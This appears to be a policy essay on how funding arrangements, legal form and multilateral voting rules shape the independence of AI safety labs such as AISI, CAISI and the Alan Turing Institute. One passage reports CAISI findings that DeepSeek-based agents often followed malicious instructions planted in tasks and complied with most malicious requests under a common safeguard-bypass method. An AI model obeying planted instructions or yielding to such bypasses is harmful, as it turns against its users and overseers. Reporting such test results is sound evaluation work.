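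The two labs will also receive help in kind. In October 2026 NVIDIA pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, with a portion for BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London. At the exchange rate of the time, the whole pledge is worth about £187 million, or three times UKRI's grant to the two labs. NVIDIA will pay for the computing through its British cloud partners, and some of the research will use NVIDIA's software.

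UKRI wants the labs to reduce Britain's reliance on large technology providers and remote data centres. NVIDIA sells most of the chips in those data centres. Researchers with plenty of free NVIDIA computing have less reason to look for methods that don't need it, even if the company puts no pressure on them. NVIDIA had not yet agreed terms when it announced the gift. The government has separately promised the labs computing worth tens of millions of pounds, which should help them refuse NVIDIA's offer if the terms are bad.

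### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the unsponsored studies reported that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did.

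The sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others on most standard measures and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment), so poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also compare its product with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reader who checks only the published methods will miss both.

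These comparisons are observational, so something other than bias may explain part of the gap. For example, a company that knows its products well may pay only for trials of those likely to succeed. The evidence on harms, which is closest to what an AI safety lab looks for, is also much more limited. The review's estimate for favourable harms results was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

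Drug companies often design the trials they pay for and hold the data. OpenAI and Anthropic will have less control over the AI Biosecurity Lab unless their contracts give it to them, so the effect of funding on results should be smaller there. The medical evidence is more worrying for a lab that lets a developer choose which version of its model to test and which rival models to compare it with. A lab should make those choices itself and publish its test plan before it sees any results.

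Earmarks can skew a whole institution's spending, as the World Health Organization (WHO) shows. By 2020–21, membership dues, which it can spend flexibly, provided only 16% of its budget. Most of the rest was voluntary money that governments and foundations had tied to particular purposes. In a 2008 *Lancet* article, David Stuckler and colleagues found that 87% of the WHO's 2006–07 budget went to infectious diseases and 12% to non-communicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, though the latter caused most deaths worldwide. The imbalance was worse in the voluntary money than in the dues.

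The difference between the two kinds of money suggests that donors' preferences shaped the agenda. It doesn't prove that donors were wrong, because infections cross borders and a vaccine can be very cheap, so an international body might sensibly spend more on infections than the number of deaths suggests. Still, the WHO's members seem to have agreed that this influence was a problem, because in 2022 they set a target of raising dues to half of the core budget by 2030–31.

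### Caps and endowments

One safeguard is to cap the share of a lab's budget that any one funder, or any one kind of funder, may provide. If the cap is a fraction k of the total and everyone else gives £A, the capped funder can give at most

A × k ÷ (1 − k).

If companies together could supply no more than a quarter of the AI Biosecurity Lab's funding, they could add at most about £33 million to its £100 million of public money. The lab would have to turn down credits with a face value of up to £167 million. How much that matters depends on whether the credits would lead to a vaccine or mostly go unused.

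The founders must also decide how to value the credits. The cap should count them at list price, unless the lab could easily switch to something cheaper, because the cost of replacing them is a better measure of the lab's dependence than their cost to the giver. The drawback is that the lab could accept fewer credits under the cap.

Caps on governments are harder to satisfy. LawZero has two government funders, and each provides about half of its public money, so it could not meet any cap below 50%. A 20% cap needs at least five funders. If one of five equal funders leaves, the others' shares rise to 25%, and the lab would have to refuse money just when it needed more. A sensible rule would give the lab a few years to replace the lost funder.

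Funders can get around a cap that covers only dues. The United States paid 22% of the WHO's dues, the maximum for any country, but most of its support came as voluntary contributions, which the cap didn't cover. A cap for an AI lab should therefore cover every kind of support, including gifts in kind.

An irrevocable endowment goes further by removing the funder's power to cut the budget. The government would transfer a large sum to an independent charity, which would invest it and spend only the returns. If the charity could safely spend 4% a year, funding AISI's £66 million budget would take an endowment of £1.65 billion. The additional £120 million for AISI, invested in the same way, would produce £4.8 million a year, or about 7% of AISI's current budget.

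An endowment that the lab is meant to use up would cost less. With returns of 3% above inflation, £563 million would pay £66 million a year for ten years. This is slightly less than the roughly £600 million AI package that CNA reported the government had announced in October 2026, so the government could afford it but would have little left for almost anything else. Ministers have a smaller precedent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK-backed AI companies to transform British cancer care* describes a £37.9 million programme for three research projects, whose new forms of funding include endowments.

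The main objection to irrevocable funding is that it stops the funder from punishing a lab for incompetence as well as for honesty. If the trustees choose their own successors, a group of friends could spend the money for decades on work that nobody needs. The Treasury's rules also discourage departments from paying out money before the recipient needs it. A British parliament can always pass another law, so a government could still take the money back, but it would have to do so in public.

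An endowment can also expose a lab to commercial influence. An endowment invested in a fund that tracks the world's stock markets would hold a good deal of Microsoft and NVIDIA stock, and the lab would lose money if one of its reports hurt their share prices. The loss would be tiny, but the lab could avoid it by excluding companies that build advanced AI or supply its developers from its investments.

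A partial endowment is probably the best compromise. It could pay for the director, a small permanent staff and the publication of results, while ministers openly decide every few years how much to add for large projects. Ministers could then shrink the lab by cutting their contribution, but they couldn't stop it from publishing.

### The exit test

A founder can check any mixture of these arrangements by asking how many months of core work would survive if the largest funder left. Core work here means the staff, testing and publication without which the lab couldn't do its job. The answer is

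R ÷ (C − I),

where R is the cash reserve, C is the monthly cost of core work, and I is the monthly income that would remain. If I is at least as large as C, the lab can carry on indefinitely.

A hypothetical lab spends £24 million a year on its core work. It gets £15 million from a ministry, £6 million from a levy and £3 million from a foundation, and it has £12 million in reserve. If the ministry stopped paying, the lab would be short £1.25 million a month and its reserve would last 9.6 months. It would need a reserve of £22.5 million to last 18 months. Eighteen months seems a reasonable minimum, since it would give the lab time to finish and publish most of its current studies and another government time to step in.

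AISI's result is close to zero because it is part of a ministry and can't own a reserve beyond ministers' control. Each of UKRI's two labs does better at first. An equal share of £60 million over six years averages £5 million a year, so the initial £8 million would last about 19 months if UKRI paid it all and then stopped.

The AI Biosecurity Lab needs a separate test for credits, because they can't be used to pay salaries. If the government withdrew and the lab had no savings, its core work would end almost at once, even with £200 million of credits unspent. If OpenAI withdrew, the lab could still pay its staff, but they might have to abandon any project that relied on OpenAI's models. The lab could prepare by making sure its most important software also works with a rival's model or one it can run on its own computers.

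The United States, which had provided about 18% of the WHO's funding, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation, and left a year later. Other donors were also cutting back, and the WHO planned to shrink its workforce by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. It couldn't simply move money from well-funded programmes to underfunded ones, because so much of that money was earmarked. A lab that runs the exit test should therefore include in I only core funding and earmarked funding that pays for core work.

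## Independence from the host government

A lab with an 18-month reserve can survive the loss of its largest grant, but the reserve won't protect its independence if a minister can replace the director or rewrite the mission. Britain and the United States have changed the names and aims of their AI labs without passing a law. Even the Alan Turing Institute, a charity with its own trustees, came under strong pressure after one letter from a minister.

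### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection that law and founding documents give a lab against the government. It depends on whether the lab has its own legal basis, who appoints its head, who can dismiss her and on what grounds, who sets the budget, and whom she reports to. Independence in practice is the lab's freedom to choose its work and state its findings. A lab can have one without the other: a minister may leave a legally powerless unit alone for years because its good reputation is useful, and the head of a well-protected agency may clear every press release with a ministry because she wants a second term.

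Political scientists measure formal independence by scoring the laws that govern an agency. Fabrizio Gilardi published the best-known scale for regulators in 2002, adapting earlier work on central banks. It has 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and internal organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the index is the average of the five group averages. Most labs have no regulatory powers, so it makes sense to drop that group and average the other four.

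Averaging the scores on Gilardi's questions about the agency's head can make a lab look more independent than it is. Suppose a single minister appoints a lab's director for five years and can remove her only for reasons unrelated to policy, such as misconduct. The lab scores 0 for the appointment, 0.6 for the term and 0.67 for dismissal, an average of 0.42. At another lab, the government and parliament jointly appoint the director for eight years, but the minister can dismiss her at will. That lab scores 0.75, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.52. Its average is higher even though its director has no protection against dismissal. A lab's founders should probably worry more about its lowest score than its average.

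Studies disagree about how far formal independence makes an agency independent in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that countries with legally independent central banks had lower inflation, but only among industrial countries. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Martino Maggetti's 2007 study of Western European regulators concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of political actors who could block a change also mattered. However, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in 2013 that agencies with stronger legal protection did tend to be more independent in practice.

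None of these studies covered research labs, which have less power than regulators and so give politicians less reason to interfere. Read cautiously, the studies suggest that legal protection helps where governments usually obey the law, and that director turnover is worth watching everywhere.

### What a minister can do, and how fast

A national lab's legal form mostly determines how quickly a government can change it and who will notice.

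| Legal form | Example | Overnight | With a budget | Only with a new law or someone else's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of a department | AISI | Rename, redirect, move or close it | Shrink it | Nothing important |
| Statutory agency | Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Issue directions on national-security grounds | Cut its grant | Change its legal functions, or close it before 2032 |
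| Contractor-run national lab | Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago | Stop or redirect work under the contract | Order less work | Rewrite the contract's main terms |
| Charity | Alan Turing Institute | Criticise it | Cut, earmark or end its grants | Change its charitable purpose or replace its trustees |

No national legal form makes a lab fully independent, because ministers can always use its budget to put pressure on it. But if the lab is established by statute, ministers must explain themselves to parliament before they change its purpose, and the delay gives opponents time to organise.

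ARIA, which funds risky research, is the most useful British model. Parliament created it in 2022 and barred ministers from dissolving it by order for ten years. But ministers can still give it directions on national-security grounds. That exception is narrow for ARIA, but it could cover almost everything an AI safety lab does, because the lab's main subjects include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

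Argonne belongs to the US Department of Energy, but a company controlled by the University of Chicago employs its staff under contract. An energy secretary who wants to dismiss an Argonne scientist has to go through an employer with an academic reputation to protect. However, federal rules limit agreements for such labs to five years at a time, so a contractor that wants to keep its contract may avoid annoying the department as renewal approaches.

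### AISI: from safety to security

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its tests were to cover abilities that criminals could misuse, the strength of systems' safeguards, loss of human control, and effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and harm to democracy. The paper promised evaluations independent of commercial pressures but placed the institute inside the minister's own department.

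Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other programmes in his department dealt with them. The institute's new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office. Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

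The two sides disagreed about how much had changed. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). Kyle said its work "won't change", but The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported worries at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence.

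Hogarth was partly right. Three of the four original areas remained, and Kyle warned in his letter that models themselves, as well as the people who misuse them, might become dangerous. AISI also still studies how AI can sway opinions, which was part of the social effects area. But the 2023 paper had listed bias as something to test, so Kyle's claim that nothing had changed is hard to accept.

This doesn't look like national capture. Kyle announced the change openly, explained it to a parliamentary committee and said who would do the work that AISI dropped. His order to test models from everywhere also made it harder to shield British or American companies. His case is weakest on the replacement for AISI's work on bias. He described the new programme as supporting people who develop remedies, but grants for remedies don't show the public how biased the leading models are. If nobody else tests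 for that, the companies that make the models benefit, whether or not Kyle intended it.

### A lab without a law

Kyle could make these changes easily because no statute protects AISI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six ways of governing AI, including AISI, on six qualities drawn from political theory. One was institutional resilience, the ability to weaken gradually under stress instead of collapsing. The paper rated AISI's resilience "strained", the second-lowest of four grades, because AISI had no legislative basis, ministers had changed its scope within 15 months, and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. The paper gave AISI some credit for releasing its testing software, Inspect, which others could keep using if AISI closed.

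These are Rost's own judgements, made with a framework he devised, and he acknowledges that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases. Still, this rating seems fair. It rests mostly on public facts, and events in July 2026 soon tested it.

On his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirms that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In late November, the footer of AISI's website still placed the institute in DSIT.

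According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford of Anthropic called the decision to split up the department "a big mistake". Downing Street replied that the split would make technology part of its plans for economic growth.

AISI survived the change of prime minister with its programme apparently intact, so it was more durable than Rost might have led readers to fear. But it survived because the new prime minister wanted to keep it, and one who wanted to close it could have done so just as quickly.

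The move also created a new conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office is responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is supposed to use AI for growth. If AISI now discovered that a chatbot used by 100,000 officials could leak their files, the finding would embarrass its own host first, whereas in 2023 it would have embarrassed several ministries.

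Staff have also moved between these roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up her full-time jobs at AISI and as the prime minister's adviser at the end of September, and become AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. Her position gives AISI a voice in ministers' decisions, but it also means that a policy adviser helps lead the lab whose findings might show that the policy is unsafe.

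In November, AISI's directors used their access to the prime minister to brief him on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, promised to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda and asked AISI to publish the letter. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. Tom Ough, in UnHerd, thought the combination of the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had changed Burnham's mind.

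The episode is good evidence that AISI can tell a prime minister something alarming and be listened to. It is weaker evidence of independence, because Burnham made the decision to publish and the warning was mainly about companies' products. A harder test would be a letter saying that the government's own AI programme was dangerous.

Ministers have not committed to a law. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer in the House of Lords in October 2025 when asked about binding regulatory functions. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that he had offered no new regulatory power and no timetable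 (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

These exchanges were mostly about power over companies, which is separate from protection against ministers. Parliament could give AISI a legal purpose, a director with a fixed term and a duty to report to MPs without giving it the power to issue fines. These changes would be compatible with Clark's argument that existing regulators should do the regulating.

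### CAISI: closer to the White House

The American institute also began without a statute, as an office inside NIST. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Its new mission still included testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but added assessing "adversary" AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the administration thought would burden American technology.

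CAISI tests American companies' products and also helps those companies resist foreign rules, which is an unusual job for a testing body. This second job gives CAISI an interest in showing that the products are safe enough to need no further rules. However, Lutnick announced the change publicly, and voters had recently elected an administration that was openly hostile to regulation.

In September 2025, CAISI published its best-known report under its new name, which compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American ones. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented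 the report as proof that American AI dominated.

His use of the report doesn't make its numbers wrong. Large differences on a common test are useful to anyone choosing a model, and testing a popular foreign system is a sensible use of public money. CAISI was also testing American systems. In the same month, OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two new security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI announced these flaws itself after fixing them, whereas CAISI and a cabinet minister publicised DeepSeek's weaknesses.

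Selective publication can mislead people even if every test is honest. Suppose a lab tests 12 domestic models and four foreign ones and finds serious flaws in half of each group. It publishes both foreign cases but only one of the six domestic ones. The public then knows of serious flaws in 50% of the foreign models and about 8% of the domestic ones, so the foreign models seem six times as likely to have them.

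CAISI had three heads in about four months in 2026. Chris Fall took over after Collin Burns was removed, then stepped down after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

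Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre in November. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

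Of the three cases here, CAISI shows the clearest signs of national capture. Its public purpose is to find out how dangerous AI systems are, but for months it has not published its findings. This suits both an administration that promotes American AI and the companies that make it. There may be an innocent explanation. Several models became much better at hacking in 2026, and officials might reasonably have decided that detailed reports would help attackers. But that would be a better reason to leave details out of a report than to publish nothing.

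Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a finding, which would be the most serious form of capture. The informal reporting line makes such evidence harder to find. If Kratsios used a meeting with three former CAISI managers to ask that a test be dropped, there might be no written order for a congressional committee to demand.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Turing Institute, founded in 2015, should be harder to capture than AISI or CAISI because it has trustees and a regulator. But it depends heavily on public grants, including £100 million over five years awarded through UKRI in 2024.

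In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, that defence and national security should form the core of the institute's work. He wanted leaders with relevant experience, and he said that the government could review the institute's long-term funding the next year. A minister can't legally order a charity to change its research, but the letter clearly implied that the institute might lose funding if its trustees refused.

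The institute was already in trouble. In December 2024, more than 90 staff had signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders. In August 2025, a group of staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, accusing the trustees of failing in their duties and warning that the institute might collapse if it lost its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September. Her successor, George Williamson, had run a government engineering centre that works for the national-security agencies.

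The Charity Commission did intervene, but its powers cover trustees, not ministers. It can ask whether the trustees have managed the charity properly and acted in its interests. Trustees who decide that changing direction is the only way to save the charity may well be doing their duty. Charity law therefore gives a lab less protection from its main funder than its separate legal status suggests.

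The institute's purpose didn't help much either, because advancing research and education in data science for the public benefit can include research on both tumours and missiles. A narrower purpose, like CERN's ban on work for military requirements, would have given the trustees a legal reason to refuse such work.

UKRI published a critical review of the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026. Some critics had called for the institute to close, but by November a midterm academic review had found "positive progress" on value for taxpayers, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). In October, the institute advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a small sign of its new direction. "Sovereign" usually means technology that a country can control without relying on foreign suppliers.

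Whether this was capture depends on which mattered more to Kyle, that the institute be better run or that it work on defence. The staff complaints and UKRI's review support the first demand, since a funder that ignored so many warnings would be failing taxpayers. They don't explain the second, because replacing a badly managed health project with a defence project wouldn't improve the management.

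The government's intervention was probably accountability where it concerned management, and political steering where it concerned subject matter. The steering was lawful and fell within the institute's broad purpose, so it would count as national capture only if it lasted and the public lost something the institute was supposed to provide. The public could suffer such a loss if the institute dropped good work on health or the environment and no one else took it over.

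### The governments' case

Ministers have a better case for controlling labs than critics of interference usually admit, because somebody has to be able to stop a lab from wasting taxpayers' money. Staff at the Turing Institute thought that its leaders and trustees were failing. A rule barring the funder from intervening would have protected those leaders from their staff as well as from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

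Elected ministers also have a good claim to set priorities. A lab with 20 spare researchers might have to choose between testing chatbots for racial bias and testing whether they help people make nerve agents. Experts can estimate how likely each harm is, but how much weight to give an everyday injustice against a rare massacre is a moral question. Chemists have no special authority to answer it, and voters can at least remove a minister whose answer they reject.

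Closeness to power can also make a lab more useful. AISI's November letter led to a cabinet committee within days, but the same letter from an independent charity might have spent weeks with a junior official. The American official who complained about coordination may have had a real problem in mind, because the White House needs quick answers if it is deciding how to test powerful models before release.

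These arguments justify control over a lab's budget and broad subjects, but not over its findings. Voters may prefer research on bioweapons to research on bias, but that gives a minister no reason to hide what the bioweapons researchers discovered. Control over subjects can still become control over findings, since a minister who forbids a question also prevents its answer. A workable rule would let ministers choose subjects in writing, with published reasons, and let the lab choose the models, design the tests and draw the conclusions.

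### Evidence of accountability and evidence of capture

Accountable direction and capture can look alike from outside, because in both cases a lab does what a minister wants. The public record helps to tell them apart.

| Question | AISI | CAISI | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did ministers make the change openly? | Yes, and explained it to a parliamentary committee | New name and mission, yes; reporting line, no | Partly: Kyle's letter reached the press |
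| Did poor performance prompt it? | No one claimed so | An official cited poor coordination | Partly: staff had complained already |
| Who took over the dropped work? | Other programmes, in part | Not clear | Not clear |
| Did the head leave under pressure? | No reports of it | The White House removed one | The chief executive resigned amid the dispute |
| Does the lab still publish? | Yes, selectively | It has stopped releasing assessments | Yes |

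No single answer proves anything, since a minister can do harm openly and a chief executive may resign because she has done a bad job. The answers are more informative together. Those for AISI mostly suggest accountability, those for CAISI suggest capture, and those for the Turing Institute are mixed.

Some missing documents would settle more than the available evidence does. For the Turing Institute, the best evidence would be the criteria reviewers used before and after Kyle's letter. Reviewers were judging performance if they applied the same standards of quality to every project and a good health project could still pass, but they were enforcing a political choice if a project's score rose mainly because it served defence. For CAISI, a list of every completed test, with its date, the model's nationality and the reason for any secrecy, would show whether officials were hiding flaws in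 American models more often than flaws in Chinese ones. Congress could ask for that list without asking for any dangerous details.

Time also helps test a government's stated reason for stopping a lab's reports. If the government cites a particular security flaw, the reports should resume once developers have repaired it. If the reports don't resume, the explanation becomes less believable with each month.

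### Germany's chance to choose

Germany still has these choices to make. Its National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the chancellor, decided in 2026 to create an AI security institute. That origin suggests the institute will treat AI mainly as a national security matter from the start, whereas AISI acquired that emphasis after 15 months. This may help the institute work with secret information and reach ministers quickly, but it could also make it harder to add work on bias later or to share results with countries outside Germany's alliances.

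An institute's legal form matters more than the committee that chose it. Bitkom wants Germany to follow the British model. AISI's technical work is worth copying, but if Germany also copied its legal form, the new institute would be as exposed to a change of minister as AISI is.

German law would instead allow a lab to be set up as an independent federal authority or a state-owned company. The constitution generally requires a federal law to create such an authority, which would at least produce a public debate about its purpose. A state-owned company is more flexible. The German government created one in 2019, the innovation agency SPRIND, and four years later parliament passed a law to loosen ministries' control over it because their rules had slowed it down.

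A statute alone wouldn't secure the institute's independence. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security, has had one for decades, but in 2022 the interior minister removed its president from his post less than two weeks after a television programme criticised his contacts. The AI institute's statute should therefore also specify who can dismiss its head and on what grounds. The Bundestag could confirm the head for a single six-year term, and the law could rule out dismissal over a finding. The National Security Council could still request an urgent test, but only in writing. Ministers may find these terms easiest to accept now, before the institute has published anything that embarrasses them.

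## Multilateral councils and voting rules

A statute can stop a minister from dismissing a lab's director, but the parliament that passed it can repeal it. A lab that many states own jointly is harder to change in this way, because an election in one country replaces only one member of its governing council. How much protection this gives depends on the voting rules. If one state pays half the budget and votes are proportional to contributions, the other members may be unable to pass any decision without its agreement.

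International bodies allocate votes in different ways. CERN gives every member state one vote. Intelsat, which ran a global network of communications satellites, gave more votes to the members that used it more. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction, ties votes to members' contributions, which are mostly parts they make for the machine.

### CERN's council

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget but has one vote on its council, like every other member. Each member may send up to two delegates. By custom, one speaks for the government and the other for the country's scientists. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories, count this pairing among the reasons for CERN's success. The pairing means an official who wants to cancel an experiment has to explain why to a physicist from her own country. But the two delegates share a single vote. CERN's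 convention also doesn't mention scientists, so a government could lawfully send two diplomats. Founders who want a scientific delegate on an AI lab's council should require one in its treaty.

CERN's council decides by simple majority by default, but the decisions most useful to someone trying to capture the organisation need more votes. The description by Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, of a council that decides by simple majority is therefore incomplete. The table is based on the 24 members CERN had at the end of 2024, when 13 had to attend for a meeting to be valid.

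| Decision | Majority required | Votes needed if all 24 vote | Votes needed if only 13 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine matters | More than half of those voting | 13 | 7 |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of those voting | 16 | 9 |
| Appointing or dismissing a director-general, starting a programme, setting members' shares of the cost, expelling a member that breaks its obligations | Two-thirds of all members | 16 | Can't pass |
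| Admitting a new member | All members | 24 | Can't pass |

An abstention can therefore have very different effects. Suppose 15 members vote for a proposal, five vote against and four abstain. A budget would pass, with 75% of the votes cast. A motion to dismiss the director-general would fail, because 15 is less than two-thirds of 24.

A government that wanted to remove CERN's director-general, as the White House removed CAISI's head, would have to persuade 15 others. CERN's convention also forbids the director-general and staff from taking instructions from any government, so they would have a reason to refuse informal requests like those CAISI's staff reportedly received.

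### Contributions, committees and immunities

Every three years CERN's council sets each member's share of the costs, based on the member's average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. A country with a tenth of the members' combined income pays roughly a tenth of the budget, though the council can reduce a poorer country's share. With this formula, CERN avoids a yearly negotiation in which a rich member could ask for favours in return for its money.

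The council can also cap the share of a programme that any member pays for, and any member taking part in the programme can then block a change to the cap. A member loses its vote if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless two-thirds of all members accept that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A government can therefore withhold up to two years' contributions in protest and still vote.

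The convention requires separate committees for science policy and finance. Every member has a representative on the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the council votes on it. This separation lets treasury officials question an experiment's cost without having to judge its scientific value. The separation is only partial, because an experiment can't go ahead without funding.

Changing a committee's powers requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. CERN's *Mandat du Comité des finances* (2022) specifies the same majority for the Finance Committee's new terms of reference. Under the default rule, seven members at a poorly attended meeting could give a finance committee control over research.

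CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, and both countries have agreed to give it immunities. CERN's convention leaves each state and CERN to settle which immunities they "agree to be necessary", rather than granting them automatically. A common protocol now also covers immunities. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2025), printed it with the convention when Slovenia ratified both.

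Immunities of this kind usually keep the host's police out of the buildings and its courts away from the files. In an AI lab, they could stop a minister from searching for the author of a critical report, or a company from asking a local judge to block the report. But they could also leave a company with no court to turn to if the lab carelessly let a thief copy the company's unreleased model. The treaty should therefore provide for independent arbitration.

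### Votes for use and payment in parts

Intelsat's treaty, which the United Nations (1981) published in its treaty series, based voting power on the board mainly on how much international telephone and other public traffic each member sent through the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. If the board couldn't agree unanimously, it could decide an important question in either of two ways:

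- At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them could approve it.
- All the governors except three could approve it, however few votes they had.

Without the second option, a governor with 40% of the votes could have blocked everything, because the others would have had only 60%. On a board of 20 governors where one had 40% of the votes and the other 19 shared the rest equally, a proposal would need the support of nine of those 19 if the largest governor backed it, and 17 if the largest governor opposed it. The largest governor would therefore have a great deal of power but no veto.

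Intelsat also had an assembly in which each state had one vote, and the board needed the assembly's consent to appoint a director general. Small users therefore had some say in who ran the system, but little in its daily operations.

Votes based on use made sense for a telephone network, but they would be dangerous for a safety lab, because the country with the biggest AI companies would probably use the lab's tests most and so gain the most votes over how the lab ran them. A private company also managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which recommends Intelsat as a partial model for advanced AI. The US government had established that company, Comsat, for the purpose. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001.

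ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear community. Europe covers 45.6% of the construction costs and the others 9.1% each, mostly by supplying components, systems and buildings, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, weights each member's vote by its contribution. But it requires the council to be unanimous to choose a director-general, set the total budget, change how members share the costs or admit a new member.

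Contributing components instead of money gives each country's industry experience with fusion technology, which makes the project easier to defend at home. But one late delivery can delay everyone. In an AI lab, a member that contributed computing from its own companies would create the same dependence as the credits offered to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

ITER's treaty also leaves the host a good deal of control. The organisation has immunities, but it must obey French law on safety, licensing and "protection from acts of malevolence", and its council can't decide these matters without Europe's agreement. People living near a reactor would probably want that. At an AI lab, however, a similar rule could give the host control over work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would make up most of the lab's research. The lab's treaty should let the host regulate the buildings and the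 storage of dangerous material, but not the choice of tests or the release of findings.

### Counting power with the Banzhaf index

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, instead counts how often a member's vote decides the result. To calculate it:

1. List every combination of members that is large enough to pass a proposal.
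2. In each combination, find the members whose departure would make the proposal fail.
3. Count how many times this happens for each member, and divide by the total for all members.

Suppose that A pays 50% of a lab's budget, B and C pay 20% each, and D pays 10%. If votes are proportional to funding and a proposal needs 51% to pass, A can pass it with any one, any two or all three of the others, which makes seven winning combinations. A is decisive in all seven, because B, C and D together have only 50%. Each of the others is decisive only once, when it is A's sole partner. A therefore has seven of the ten decisive votes, or 70%.

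The table shows the results under four voting rules. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible patterns of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Does A have a veto? | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of contributions | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Yes | 7 |
| One vote each, three needed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | No | 5 |
| Three members and 51% of contributions | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Yes | 4 |
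| Three members and 51%, with shares capped at 40, 25, 25 and 10 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | No | 5 |

A double majority, which requires enough members as well as enough money, reduces A's power from 70% to 40%. A keeps its veto, however, because B, C and D together still have only 50% of the contributions. With the cap, they have 60% and can act without A.

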